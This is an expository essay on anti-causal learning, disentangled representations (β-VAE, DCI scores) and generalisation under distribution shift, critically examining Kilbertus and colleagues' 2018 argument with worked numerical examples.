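# Anti-causal learning, disentangled representations and generalisation under distribution shift

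## Encoders, decoders, factors of variation and kinds of distribution shift

Anti-causal learning means training a model to predict a cause from its effect. Most image recognition is anti-causal, because an object in front of the camera produces the picture and the model infers the object from the picture. Such models usually do well on new pictures from the same source as their training data, but often do much worse under distribution shift, when the pictures come from a different source. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argued in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that predicting causes from effects is a large part of the reason. In a related line of research, researchers aim to solve this problem with disentangled representations, which are internal descriptions of the picture that hold separate properties, such as colour and position, in separate places.

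### Factors, encoders and decoders

Suppose a program draws images of a single white heart or square on a black background, and the shape is small, medium or large. Shape and size are the factors of variation, meaning properties that vary independently in the process generating the data. Real test sets are only somewhat richer. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes dSprites, which has low-resolution images of simple shapes with five factors: shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a room and has six factors. These sets are attractive because researchers can render every combination of factors and know the true factors behind every image, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

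An encoder is a network that maps an observation x, such as an image, to a short vector of numbers z, called the latent code. A decoder maps a latent code back to an observation. An autoencoder combines the two, which are trained together without labels to make the decoder's reconstruction from z close to x. A 64-by-64 grayscale image has 4,096 pixel values and the code may have only ten, so the networks can reconstruct images accurately only by exploiting regularities in them. Training does not determine which number in the code represents which property of the image.

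The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a probabilistic version of the autoencoder. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which define a distribution q(z|x) over codes for the image. Training samples a code from this distribution, and the decoder gives the probability p(x|z) of the original image under that code. The prior p(z) is a fixed reference distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model, but calculating it exactly is intractable. Training instead maximises the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds log p(x). *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives this bound.

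Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added one adjustable number, β, to that bound. The β-VAE maximises

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where E is the average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term rewards reconstruction: it is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, here how far the code for this image departs from the prior. If a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whatever the image, its divergence is zero and it carries no information. Shifting the mean from image to image, or narrowing the spread, makes the coordinate informative and raises the divergence. The KL term thus limits how much information passes through the code, and β sets the price. At β = 1 the formula is that of the ordinary VAE.

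*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect of the penalty on information with two small experiments. The first used images of a single blurred blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. The second fed the true factors of dSprites through a channel of limited capacity and gradually widened it. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the reconstructions got only the position right. Size was added at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Position comes first because a shape that is a few pixels off ruins a pixel-by-pixel match. The order therefore reflects how many pixels a factor changes, which may not match how much the factor matters to a later task.

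A high β also makes the reconstructions lose fine detail. Burgess and colleagues hypothesise that the coordinates line up with the true factors because the encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, so it can give position and size different precision only by putting them in different coordinates. Schott and colleagues note that, without supervision or further assumptions, there is no theoretical guarantee of recovering the true factors.

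### Disentangled representations and the DCI score

A disentangled representation is a latent code in which each factor of variation has its own coordinate or group of coordinates. For the hearts and squares, one number would change with shape but not size, and another would change with size but not shape. The coordinates must do more than be statistically independent, since Higgins and colleagues point out that classical methods such as principal component analysis give independent coordinates that in general do not align with the factors. There is no single accepted definition beyond this rough description, and researchers have proposed several competing measures instead.

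A common measure of disentanglement is DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. The evaluator trains a simple predictor, the probe, to recover each factor from the codes of many images whose factors are known, then records how much each coordinate of the code contributed. With a linear probe, the contribution is the absolute value of the coordinate's weight. With a random forest, it is the share of decision splits that use the coordinate. These contributions form a matrix R, where row i, column j gives the importance of coordinate i for factor j. Each column sums to 1.

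The disentanglement score D measures whether each coordinate serves a single factor. For coordinate i, divide its row by the row's total to get shares, and take

Dᵢ = 1 − H(shares of coordinate i)

where H is the entropy, −Σ s log s over the shares s, with the logarithm to the base of the number of factors. One factor taking the whole share gives Dᵢ = 1, and equal shares give Dᵢ = 0. The overall D is an average weighted by each coordinate's total importance, so unused coordinates do not count. Completeness C applies the same formula to the columns, with the number of coordinates as the base, and measures whether each factor sits in a single coordinate. Informativeness I measures how well the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and Williams reported it as an error, so lower was better; Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, subtract the error from 1, so that 1 is the best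 score on all three.

The table gives an example with two factors, shape and size. We assume the probe is strong enough to recover both exactly, so I = 1 in every row.

| Latent code | Importance of each coordinate for shape | Importance of each coordinate for size | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate for each factor | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same with some leakage | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
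| Shape plus size, shape minus size | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape in one coordinate, size spread over two | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Both factors packed into one coordinate, the other unused | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, adding and subtracting the two coordinates recovers shape and size exactly, yet the code has the worst possible D. Eastwood and colleagues also use this case. D measures whether the factors lie along the axes of the code, not whether the information is present or easy to extract. Any network on top of the code could undo this mixing in its first layer, so it is not obvious that a higher D should improve anything downstream.

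The score depends on the probe. On rendered images of a teapot, Eastwood and Williams gave the same β-VAE code a D of 0.66 with a linear probe and 0.90 with a random forest. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) criticises the entropy formula. When a coordinate reflects one factor well and many others equally poorly, its weak links to the others can add up to a large entropy, which lowers the score. The paper gives an example of a code that separates the factors properly but scores only 0.6. DCI also needs many images with known factors, which largely confines it to artificial data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 10,000 images to train the probe and 5,000 to test it.

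### Causal and anti-causal prediction

The intention to write a 7 is a brain state that causes a chain of movements, which leave ink on the page. Predicting the image from the intention is causal prediction, because it goes from cause to effect, while recognising the digit from the image is anti-causal prediction, because it goes from effect to cause. Kilbertus and colleagues, who give this example, admit that it is idealised. The label "7" covers many different brain states, including intentions to write a 7 with a dash through the stem, and a training set may contain no dashed sevens.

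They describe an autoencoder's decoder, which maps code to image, as running in the causal direction, and its encoder as running in the anti-causal direction. This is strictly true only if the latent code corresponds to the real causes of the image, which good reconstruction does not guarantee. For example, a decoder can draw perfect hearts from the sum-and-difference code in the table, even though that code mixes the causes together.

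Direction matters because of an assumption about nature, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) states it for systems of many variables: the process that generates the data consists of autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other. For one cause and one effect, the mechanism that turns cause into effect contains no information about the distribution of the causes and does not change when that distribution does.

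Their example is a set of weather stations with altitude A and average yearly temperature T. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(A, T) = p(A) · p(T|A) = p(T) · p(A|T)

Both splits are correct for any one country. Between Austria and Switzerland, p(A) differs because the stations stand at different altitudes, but p(T|A) should be roughly the same because the same physics makes high places cold. The other split, p(T)p(A|T), has no such stable part. In an invented example, 80% of high stations and 20% of low ones are cold. In a country where half the stations are high, 80% of the cold stations are high. In a country where only a fifth are high, the share falls to 50%. A model fitted in the first country to infer altitude from temperature would therefore be wrong in the second, even though the physics is the same.

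### How test data can differ from training data

Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution. "Out-of-distribution" is too broad a category to be useful, because a method may work under one kind of change and fail under another. The table separates six cases, each illustrated with the hearts and squares.

| Change | What it means | Example |
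|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs changes; the probability of each label given the input stays the same | Most training images are small and most test images large, for hearts and squares alike |
| Label shift | The frequencies of the labels change; the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same | Half the training images are hearts, and nine tenths of the test images are |
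| Adversarial perturbation | Someone changes an input slightly and on purpose so that the model errs | A faint change to the pixels of a large square makes a classifier output "heart" |
| New combinations | Each factor value occurs in training, but some combinations do not | Training: small hearts, large squares. Test: large hearts, small squares |
| Interpolation | A test value lies between the values in training | Training: small and large hearts. Test: medium hearts |
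| Extrapolation | A test value lies outside the range in training | Training: small and medium hearts. Test: large hearts |

Covariate shift and label shift look alike when every image shows its shape clearly, but label shift changes the correct predictions for ambiguous images. For example, a blob may be so small that a heart and a square produce it equally often. If half the training images are hearts, the correct prediction for the blob is "heart with probability 0.5". That prediction stays correct under the covariate shift in the table, but under the label shift the correct probability rises to 0.9.

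An adversarial perturbation differs from both in that an attacker searches for it. The attacker typically looks for the change that most disturbs the classifier's output while keeping the altered image, called an adversarial example, within a small pixel-by-pixel distance of the original. Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, counts this as a tiny, targeted violation of the assumption that test and training data share a distribution. Average accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier handles adversarial examples.

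The last three rows are the held-out tests of Schott and colleagues. They leave certain factor values or combinations out of the training set and test on exactly those, while the function that maps factors to images stays the same. Success on the first of these tests is called compositional generalisation, which means correct behaviour on combinations of factor values never seen together in training, though each value was seen. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a penguin in the desert, shown to a model that has seen penguins only in snow. The toy example shows why this test is hard. If all training hearts are small and all training squares are large, a classifier can classify every training image correctly by using size and ignoring shape, but it will then get every test image wrong.

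### Discriminative and generative classifiers

A discriminative classifier models p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, directly, and picks the label with the highest value. The standard image-recognition network is one. A generative classifier models the input given each label, p(x|y), together with the label frequencies p(y), and gets to the same quantity by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x)

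The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the y with the largest p(x|y) · p(y). When labels cause images, p(x|y) is the causal mechanism and p(y) is the distribution of the causes. For the blob, p(x|y) is equal for hearts and squares, so using the new frequency of hearts changes the probability of a heart from 0.5 to 0.9 without retraining the image model. However, p(x|y) has to account for the whole image, including everything irrelevant to the label. It is also rarely known exactly, but a VAE for each label gives a lower bound on log p(x|y) that can be used instead.

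Decoder inversion is a related procedure that yields a latent code instead of a label. It finds the code from which a decoder reproduces a given observation, either by searching step by step or by training an encoder to produce it. Brady and colleagues call methods of this sort generative. They stress that the distinction depends on whether the code comes from inverting a learned decoder or from an encoder trained without that aim, not on whether the method has an encoder or a decoder.

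Kilbertus and colleagues held that adversarial examples, failures under covariate shift and the limits of disentangled representations all stem from anti-causal prediction, and that searching a causal model and checking the result against the observation would remove them. Higgins and colleagues expected that, with a disentangled code, what a model learns about one factor would carry over to new settings of the others. Either proposal can be adopted without the other, since a discriminative classifier can use a disentangled code and a generative classifier can use a tangled one. Whether anti-causal prediction explains why models fail when the data change is therefore a separate question from whether disentangling the factors of variation makes them fail less.

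## The argument that recovering causes from effects generalises badly

Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation. Weak generalisation is accuracy on new data from the training distribution. They regard it as a form of interpolation, because a large enough training set covers everything the distribution can produce. Strong generalisation is accuracy outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of values that can occur under it. They accept that networks often achieve weak generalisation when inferring causes from effects. They claim that there are reasons to expect strong generalisation from a model that predicts effects from causes, but no such reasons for a model that infers causes from effects. They consider only pairs of variables in which one causes the other and no third variable influences both.

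### Why a causal model might extrapolate

The argument starts from the assumption that universal, continuous laws govern the world, an idea that goes back to Leibniz's axiom that nature makes no jumps. Together with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, this assumption implies that a mechanism works the same way on causes that never occurred in training. For example, a person's hand turns the intention to write a G into ink by the same process it uses for a 7, even if the training set contains only digits.

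A model benefits from this only if it has learned the mechanism itself. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, distinguished imitating a mechanism from identifying it. A model that imitates the mechanism matches its outputs on data like the training data, while a model that identifies it also matches them on other data. Kilbertus and colleagues assume without proof that models fitted to causal mechanisms approximately identify them, and call this an "intuitive belief".

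Continuity alone does not justify the belief. Suppose a mechanism doubles its input c, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The function 2c fits the data perfectly, and so does one that equals 2c up to c = 1 and stays at 2 after that. Both are continuous, but for an input of 3 the first gives 6 and the second gives 2. A small neural network can represent either, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one it learns.

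Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues had already warned in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that the prediction rule may need to change between training and testing, even if the probability of the effect given the cause stays the same. Although this invariance means that one rule would work everywhere, a learner with finite data may instead choose a simple function that fits well where training inputs are common and badly where test inputs are common. Brady and colleagues call the 2018 claim a conjecture and offer a formal justification of it for a restricted class of image-generating functions.

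### What hard-to-invert functions show

The remaining premise is that the inverse of a simple function can be unstable or slow to compute. If so, a model might easily identify nature's mechanism and still have no easy way to invert it. Kilbertus and colleagues collect examples from several fields, and note that some have no direct connection to machine learning.

One group of arguments comes from the theory of inverse problems. A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution, has several, or has one that changes drastically when the data change slightly. These arguments assume a unique solution exists and consider only the instability. Deblurring a photograph is a typical case. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels and almost erases fine detail, so undoing it means amplifying what is left of that detail, which also amplifies the noise.

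Another group concerns the amount of computation needed. Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. Multiplying two large primes is fast, for example, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The subset sum problem is to find which numbers from a list add up to a given total. Adding up a selection is easy, but finding one with the required total can mean checking every possible selection. For the list 3, 5, 8 and 13, there are only 16. A list of 50 numbers has more than 10¹⁵, and no known algorithm is efficient on every list.

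These examples show that a problem can be easy in one direction and hard in the other. They are much weaker evidence about image recognition, because cryptographers choose functions that are hard to invert, and the hardness of subset sum concerns its worst cases. Kilbertus and colleagues themselves say that some anti-causal mappings are as easy to learn as their causal counterparts, and that the task can become easy when only a high-level property of the cause matters. Factoring illustrates the second point, since a number's last digit is enough to tell whether 2 is a factor.

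Computational hardness also does not match the failures that need explaining. A network that could not factor large numbers would do badly even on its own training distribution, whereas image classifiers do well on theirs and badly elsewhere. The 2018 paper's answer is that, with enough data, a network can approximate even a complicated inverse within the range of the training data. It might therefore interpolate successfully without finding a rule that extends further. This is possible, but the examples from cryptography do not show that it happens.

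Mathematical formulas are a still weaker analogy. Kilbertus and colleagues list the function x + sin x as another sign of difficulty, because its inverse cannot be written with elementary functions. But the function never decreases, so a few lines of code can find the inverse to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval. Inversion does cause trouble near x = π, where the curve is almost flat and an error of 0.00017 in the output moves the recovered x by 0.1.

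They also cite a 2010 argument by Janzing and Schölkopf that the causal direction has the shorter description, measured by the length of the shortest computer program. Brady and colleagues state this principle in terms of whole distributions: p(cause) · p(effect|cause) is generally less complex than p(effect) · p(cause|effect). The principle is more plausible in this form than as a claim about individual functions, because a program for the inverse of a known function need only be a few lines longer than the function itself. It can try every possible cause, run the mechanism on each and return the match, though this may take impractically long.

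An example from Schölkopf and colleagues is closer to ordinary machine learning than any of these. The effect is the cause plus independent noise, and both are uniformly distributed. To put numbers on it, let the causes range from 0 to 1 and the noise from 0 to 0.5. The average effect of a cause c is then c + 0.25, a straight line. The average cause of an effect e is a line with two bends:

- e/2 for effects up to 0.5
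- e − 0.25 for effects between 0.5 and 1
- e/2 + 0.25 for effects above 1

If the causes range from 0 to 2 instead, the forward line continues unchanged, but the second bend in the backward line moves from 1 to 2. For an effect of 1.2, a model fitted to the old data still predicts 0.85, although the correct average is now 0.95. The backward rule is more complicated here, and it depends on which causes were common in training. Neither problem is related to how much computation an inverse takes.

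### An inverse that magnifies errors

The following mechanism turns two causes into two measurements:

f(a, b) = (a, 0.01b)

The causes (2, 3) produce the measurements (2, 0.03). If an error of 0.01 raises the second measurement to 0.04, exact inversion gives (2, 4). The recovered b changes by 1, a hundred times the error, whereas the same error in the first measurement would change a by only 0.01. The error in the second measurement is harmless if the label depends only on a, but if the label depends on whether b exceeds 3.5, the classifier is now wrong. An attacker could produce this error deliberately.

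The inverse, which maps measurements (u, v) to (u, 100v), is as simple as f. Without noise, a linear model trained on causes between 0 and 1 learns the inverse exactly and is still correct at b = 1,000. An unstable inverse can therefore generalise outside the training range.

Instability can also occur in the causal direction. If nature multiplied b by 100 instead of dividing it by 100, errors would grow when predicting effects and shrink when recovering causes. Weather forecasting predicts effects from causes, yet small errors in today's measurements can ruin a forecast for two weeks ahead. Kilbertus and colleagues say that we can reasonably assume stability in the causal direction, but the independence of cause and mechanism does not imply it, because a mechanism can be the same everywhere and still turn small changes in its input into large changes in its output.

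### Searching through the causes

Kilbertus and colleagues propose using the causal model to search for the cause. Their Proposition 1 assumes a deterministic mechanism f, a finite set of possible causes, and the ability to run f on any of them. It states that for every observation e one can determine whether e has a cause and, if it does, find one. The proof is the procedure itself:

1. Pick a candidate cause c that the search has not yet tried.
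2. Run the mechanism forward to get f(c).
3. If f(c) equals e, stop and return c. Otherwise go back to the first step.
4. If no candidates remain, report that e has no cause.

For example, one could classify a picture of a cat by running a photorealistic renderer over a large library of objects, seen from all angles, until a rendering matches the picture. The label is the name of the rendered object. This procedure needs no training data from the anti-causal direction, so it can recognise strange or rare causes as easily as common ones, as long as they are in the library.

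The search is also impractically slow without help. A scene with ten properties that can each take 100 values has 10²⁰ possible settings, and a computer that rendered a million of them per second would need about three million years to try them all. With infinitely many causes, the search may never end. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore suggest that an ordinary anti-causal network should propose likely causes and that the causal model should check them. They point out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a network to suggest moves and then evaluates them by searching ahead with the rules of the game. In a similar way, physicists estimate the masses and spins of merging black holes by simulating gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of parameter settings and matching them with the recorded signal.

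The paper concludes from Proposition 1 that the procedure "cannot be fooled". It argues that the procedure never assigns a wrong label because each cause has one label and produces one effect. If someone manipulates an image so heavily that no cause could have produced it, the search finds no match and gives no label. Kilbertus and colleagues allow one exception, where an attacker exploits imperfections of the renderer.

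The reasoning has a gap because different causes can produce the same effect, even when each cause produces only one effect. For example, a hurried 1 and a hurried 7 can leave the same mark on paper. The search then returns whichever matching intention it tries first, so the label may be wrong even if the causal model is perfect. Proposition 1 guarantees only that the search finds a possible cause. A complete search would find every match, but choosing among them requires knowing how often people write each digit, which is information about the distribution of causes, not the mechanism. Given those frequencies, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label, and one can recalculate these probabilities when the frequencies change.

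Exact matching creates another problem. An attacker who changes a single pixel by the smallest possible amount can leave the image without an exact match, and the procedure then gives no label for a picture that any person would recognise. Camera noise would have the same effect on nearly every real photograph. In this sense the corollary is true because the procedure abstains, just as a classifier that always abstains is never wrong.

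A search can allow for errors by accepting the closest match instead of an exact one. The closest match is guaranteed to have the right label if noise or an attacker can move an observation by at most ε and causes with different labels always produce effects more than 2ε apart. In the example above, values of b that differ by 1 produce measurements that differ by 0.01, so the guarantee covers only errors of less than 0.005. With the erroneous measurement of 0.04, the search returns b = 4, as direct inversion does. Searching does not make the inverse more stable, because noise has already obscured the information about b.

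Search can still help when the distribution of causes changes. In the same example, suppose that b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and that the second measurement contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. An encoder trained to minimise its squared error learns to multiply the measurement by 80 instead of 100. Large measurements are partly due to noise, so pulling the estimates towards the training mean makes them more accurate on average. A forward model trained on the same data learns the factor 0.01, which doesn't depend on the distribution of b, so searching with it amounts to multiplying the measurement by 100. The table compares the two methods when all the causes at test time have b = 10.

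| Method | Typical error in b on training-like data | Typical error when b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.89 | 2.15 |
| Closest match under the forward model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, assuming Gaussian causes and noise and unlimited training data. The encoder has a lower error than the search on the training distribution and a clearly higher one outside it, as Kilbertus and colleagues describe. But the search still has an error a hundred times the size of the noise, so it would not stop an attacker who can change the measurement by 0.01.

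In practice the causal model is itself a trained network, so even the guarantee about distances may not hold for the true labels. In 2019, Fetaya and colleagues published a counterexample showing that a nearly perfect learned model can still be open to attack.

### Encoders, decoders and disentangling

Kilbertus and colleagues apply the same reasoning to autoencoders. If the latent code contains the causes of the image and the decoder implements the mechanism, one may expect the decoder to work on new kinds of data, but there is no reason to expect this of the encoder. During training, the decoder constrains the encoder, since a code from which it cannot reconstruct the image increases the loss. If the decoder were the true mechanism, only valid causes would keep the loss low.

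Two things weaken this check. The decoder is learned together with the encoder, so it can adapt to a bad code instead of exposing it. The check also normally ends with training. After that, the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to a code in a single pass, and nobody runs the decoder to see whether the code reproduces the image.

Kilbertus and colleagues divide disentangling into two tasks. The first is to discover the latent dimensions, for instance that pictures of hearts and squares vary in shape and size. The second is to place each example in those dimensions, for instance that a particular picture shows a heart of a particular size. Solving the first does not solve the second. Someone with a perfect 3D renderer knows every dimension, because each has its own slider, but may still struggle to find the settings that reproduce a given photograph. Kilbertus and colleagues say that leading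 methods concentrate on the first task and largely disregard the difficulty of the second.

A disentanglement score measures the layout of the code on the images used to calculate it. An encoder trained only on small hearts and large squares can get a perfect score on more pictures of the same kind and still give a large heart the wrong code.

They also argue that the usual kind of encoder, a feed-forward network, cannot keep proposing and checking causes until one fits, because it performs a fixed number of steps for every input. A recurrent network could in principle do this, since it can repeat the same steps as often as necessary. As evidence, they cite a 2016 model by Eslami and colleagues that inferred the contents of a scene iteratively and could identify more objects at once than it had seen together in training.

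The limit applies to mappings that require a long search, but it is not absolute. If the set of causes is finite, a large enough feed-forward network could try all of them in a fixed number of steps. A smaller network could carry out a fixed number of search steps, which may be enough when the first guess is good. For an inverse such as (u, 100v), a single layer is enough. The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to invert the process that produces images, which the analogies with cryptography and subset sum do not establish.

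### Adversarial examples in the causal direction

Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) regard adversarial examples as a failure of strong generalisation. They say that, to their knowledge, researchers had demonstrated such examples only for anti-causal tasks. An attack by Kos and colleagues (2017) on a VAE, a generative model, appears to be an exception, but Kilbertus and colleagues reply that it targeted the encoder, which is the anti-causal part of the model.

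In 2019, Schölkopf turned this into a general hypothesis that when a model predicts effects from causes, adversarial examples "should be impossible, or at least harder to find". He reasons that causal mechanisms are properties of nature, so a classifier that has learned one should be fairly robust. As support, he cites a defence that classifies images by modelling how labels produce them. This defence uses a causal model to solve an anti-causal task, so it does not test whether tasks that run in the causal direction are harder to attack.

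The reason is also weaker than it looks. A mechanism that stays the same when the distribution of causes changes can still be very sensitive to each individual cause, as with the version of f that multiplies b by 100. Even if the mechanism is not sensitive, the network only approximates it, and an attacker can look for inputs where the approximation is poor. The lack of attacks on causal tasks before 2018 is weak evidence, since most research on adversarial examples concerned image recognition.

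### Whether images cause their labels

All of this assumes that recognising an object means inferring a cause. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues used the handwritten 7 as an example of a label that causes its image. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues disagree in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper about learning predictors that stay valid across several environments. It ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom argues that most supervised learning is causal. Training labels for images usually come from people who looked at the images, so the image causes the label. A classifier that predicts these labels is imitating the annotators, and if annotators label in much the same way everywhere, p(label|image) should be stable.

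The student's friend mentions exceptions. If the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, for example, nobody derived the label from the image. Recovering the factors of variation behind an image is also anti-causal, because it means reversing the natural process that produced the image. So even if Arjovsky and colleagues are right about classification, their objection does not affect what the 2018 paper says about disentangling.

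Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give a practical test: would the label have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand? By this test, predicting a biopsy result from a photograph of a skin lesion is anti-causal, because editing the photograph does not change the tissue. Predicting whether a doctor who looks at the photograph will call the lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" is causal. Segmentation, in which annotators outline tumours or organs in a scan, is also causal, but segmentation networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. This counts against the hypothesis that causal tasks are safe from them.

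The reply to Arjovsky is that the label stands for something that existed before the image did. Castro and colleagues themselves suggest that if an experienced doctor's labels nearly always agree with the biopsy, one could treat them as a proxy for the disease, and the task would be anti-causal after all. They add that there may not always be a single correct answer. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) generalises the reply by assuming that hidden variables, such as the real object and its properties, cause both the image and the label. When annotators make few errors, the label is a good substitute for the hidden variables and the problem reduces to the anti-causal case. Recognition then combines an anti-causal step from the image to the hidden variables with a causal step from those variables to the label.

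The two views lead to the same predictions for clear images but differ for ambiguous ones, such as the blob that a heart and a square produce equally often. If the label is the shape that the program drew, the blob is more likely to be a heart once hearts become more common. If the label is the opinion of annotators who see only the blob, their answers should remain evenly split, and correcting for the new frequency of hearts would make the predictions worse. The right view therefore depends on how the labels were produced. The same set of digits could belong to either case, since a researcher might tell people which digits to write or might show people finished digits and ask what they are.

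Some researchers have looked for evidence in semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images to a small labelled set. If images cause labels, and causes carry no information about the mechanisms that produce their effects, the unlabelled images should not help. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that they often improve image classification, and cites this as support for the anti-causal view. The support is limited because, as Castro and colleagues point out, unlabelled data can also help in causal tasks by making an imperfect model's estimates less variable.

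Using adversarial examples to settle the matter would be circular. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that image classifiers are too easy to fool for the causal view to be accurate. Anyone who concludes from this that classification is anti-causal cannot then use that conclusion to explain why classifiers are easy to fool.

Arjovsky and colleagues recognise that the causal view also does not imply that classifiers should generalise well. In their opening thought experiment, most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. A network trained on them fails to recognise cows on a beach because it has learned to classify the landscape. Annotators would call the animal a cow whether it stood in a pasture or on a beach, so p(label|image) is the same and the task is causal by the editing test. The network still fails because the landscape and the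 animal's shape predict the training labels almost equally well. The model of the doubling mechanism has the same problem, since its training data fit two functions that disagree for inputs above 1.

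## What probability theory says about causal direction and shifting data

When the data distribution changes, the causal direction helps determine which conditional probabilities stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues worked through the cases for an input X and a label Y, one of which causes the other. They assumed that nothing else influences both and that the principle of independent causal mechanisms holds, under which a change in p(cause) gives no reason to expect a change in p(effect|cause), or vice versa. Below, a prime marks a distribution at test time, so p′(Y) is the new label frequencies.

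### When the input causes the label

If X causes Y, the mechanism is p(Y|X), which stays the same when p(X) changes. This is called covariate shift. The 2012 paper gives the example of RNA splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. If the splicing machinery works the same way in different species, a model that predicts splicing from a genetic sequence might also work on a new species, even though the sequences differ.

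Even so, a simple function fitted to limited data can fail where training inputs were rare. Suppose Y = X², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The best line is X − 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 in that range. At X = 3 it gives 2.83, but the correct answer is 9.

One remedy is importance weighting, which *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2019) describes as one of the two main families of methods for covariate shift. It multiplies each training example's loss by p′(X)/p(X), which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. If the test inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the weights remove the lower half of the training set and double the influence of the upper half. The best line becomes 1.5X − 0.54, which reduces the root-mean-square error on the test inputs from 0.075 to 0.019. Importance weighting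 can't help with test inputs above 1, because there are no training examples there to reweight.

### When the label causes the input

If Y causes X, the mechanism is p(X|Y), and p(Y|X) depends on both the mechanism and the label frequencies. For example, a medical test might be positive for 90% of people with a disease and negative for 90% of people without it. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each of two populations.

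| Share who are sick | Sick and positive | Healthy and positive | Sick and negative | Healthy and negative | Chance that a positive person is sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 5 | 855 | 32% |

The test works equally well in both populations, but a model trained in the first would be badly overconfident about positive results in the second. The share of positive results also falls from 50% to 14%, so someone who saw only the unlabelled results might mistake the change for covariate shift. Importance weighting would not help, because giving less weight to positive results does not change the proportion of them that come from sick people.

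The covariate shift assumption also generally fails if the change acts directly on the inputs. If a new laboratory's equipment produces more false positives, a positive result there is weaker evidence of disease. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that when an outside influence changes the inputs, assuming covariate shift implicitly treats all the inputs as causes of the label. The assumption can still hold, for example, if a clinic simply selects more people who tested positive, because p(Y|X) then stays the same even though Y causes X.

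Bayes' rule corrects for new label frequencies:

p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p′(y) / p(y)

The correction multiplies each label's old probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a positive result, the products are 0.9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.09 for "sick" and 0.1 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.19 for "healthy". The corrected probability of disease is 0.09/0.28, or 32%.

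Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling p(X|Y) and then applying Bayes' rule. But the calculation above starts from p(y|x), so a discriminative classifier can also correct for label shift if its probabilities are accurate. Label shift alone is therefore a weak reason to build a generative classifier.

### Finding the new label frequencies

We can estimate the new label frequencies from unlabelled inputs. If a share π of the population is sick, the share of positive results is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π. If 14% of results are positive, then π = 5%. This works because each value of π gives a different share of positives.

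Schölkopf and colleagues call p(X|Y) injective if different label distributions always produce different input distributions. When both variables have finitely many values, p(X|Y) is a matrix of probabilities, and it is injective exactly when its rank equals the number of labels. This requires at least as many possible inputs as labels, so a test with two outcomes cannot reveal the frequencies of three diseases.

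A matrix can have full rank and still give an estimate of π that is too noisy to be useful. With 1,000 unlabelled results at 5% prevalence, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the test were right only 55% of the time for both groups, the share of positives would be 0.45 + 0.1π, and the standard error would be about 16 percentage points.

The method also assumes that only the label frequencies have changed. A fall to 14% positives could also mean that half the population is still sick and the test now detects only 18% of cases. Unlabelled results from a two-outcome test are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but richer inputs sometimes are. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch one case, in which the effect is a function of the cause plus Gaussian noise, and the function's output is not itself a sum of independent random parts. Removing the widest Gaussian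 that leaves a valid distribution then separates the noise from the cause's contribution and shows which of them has changed.

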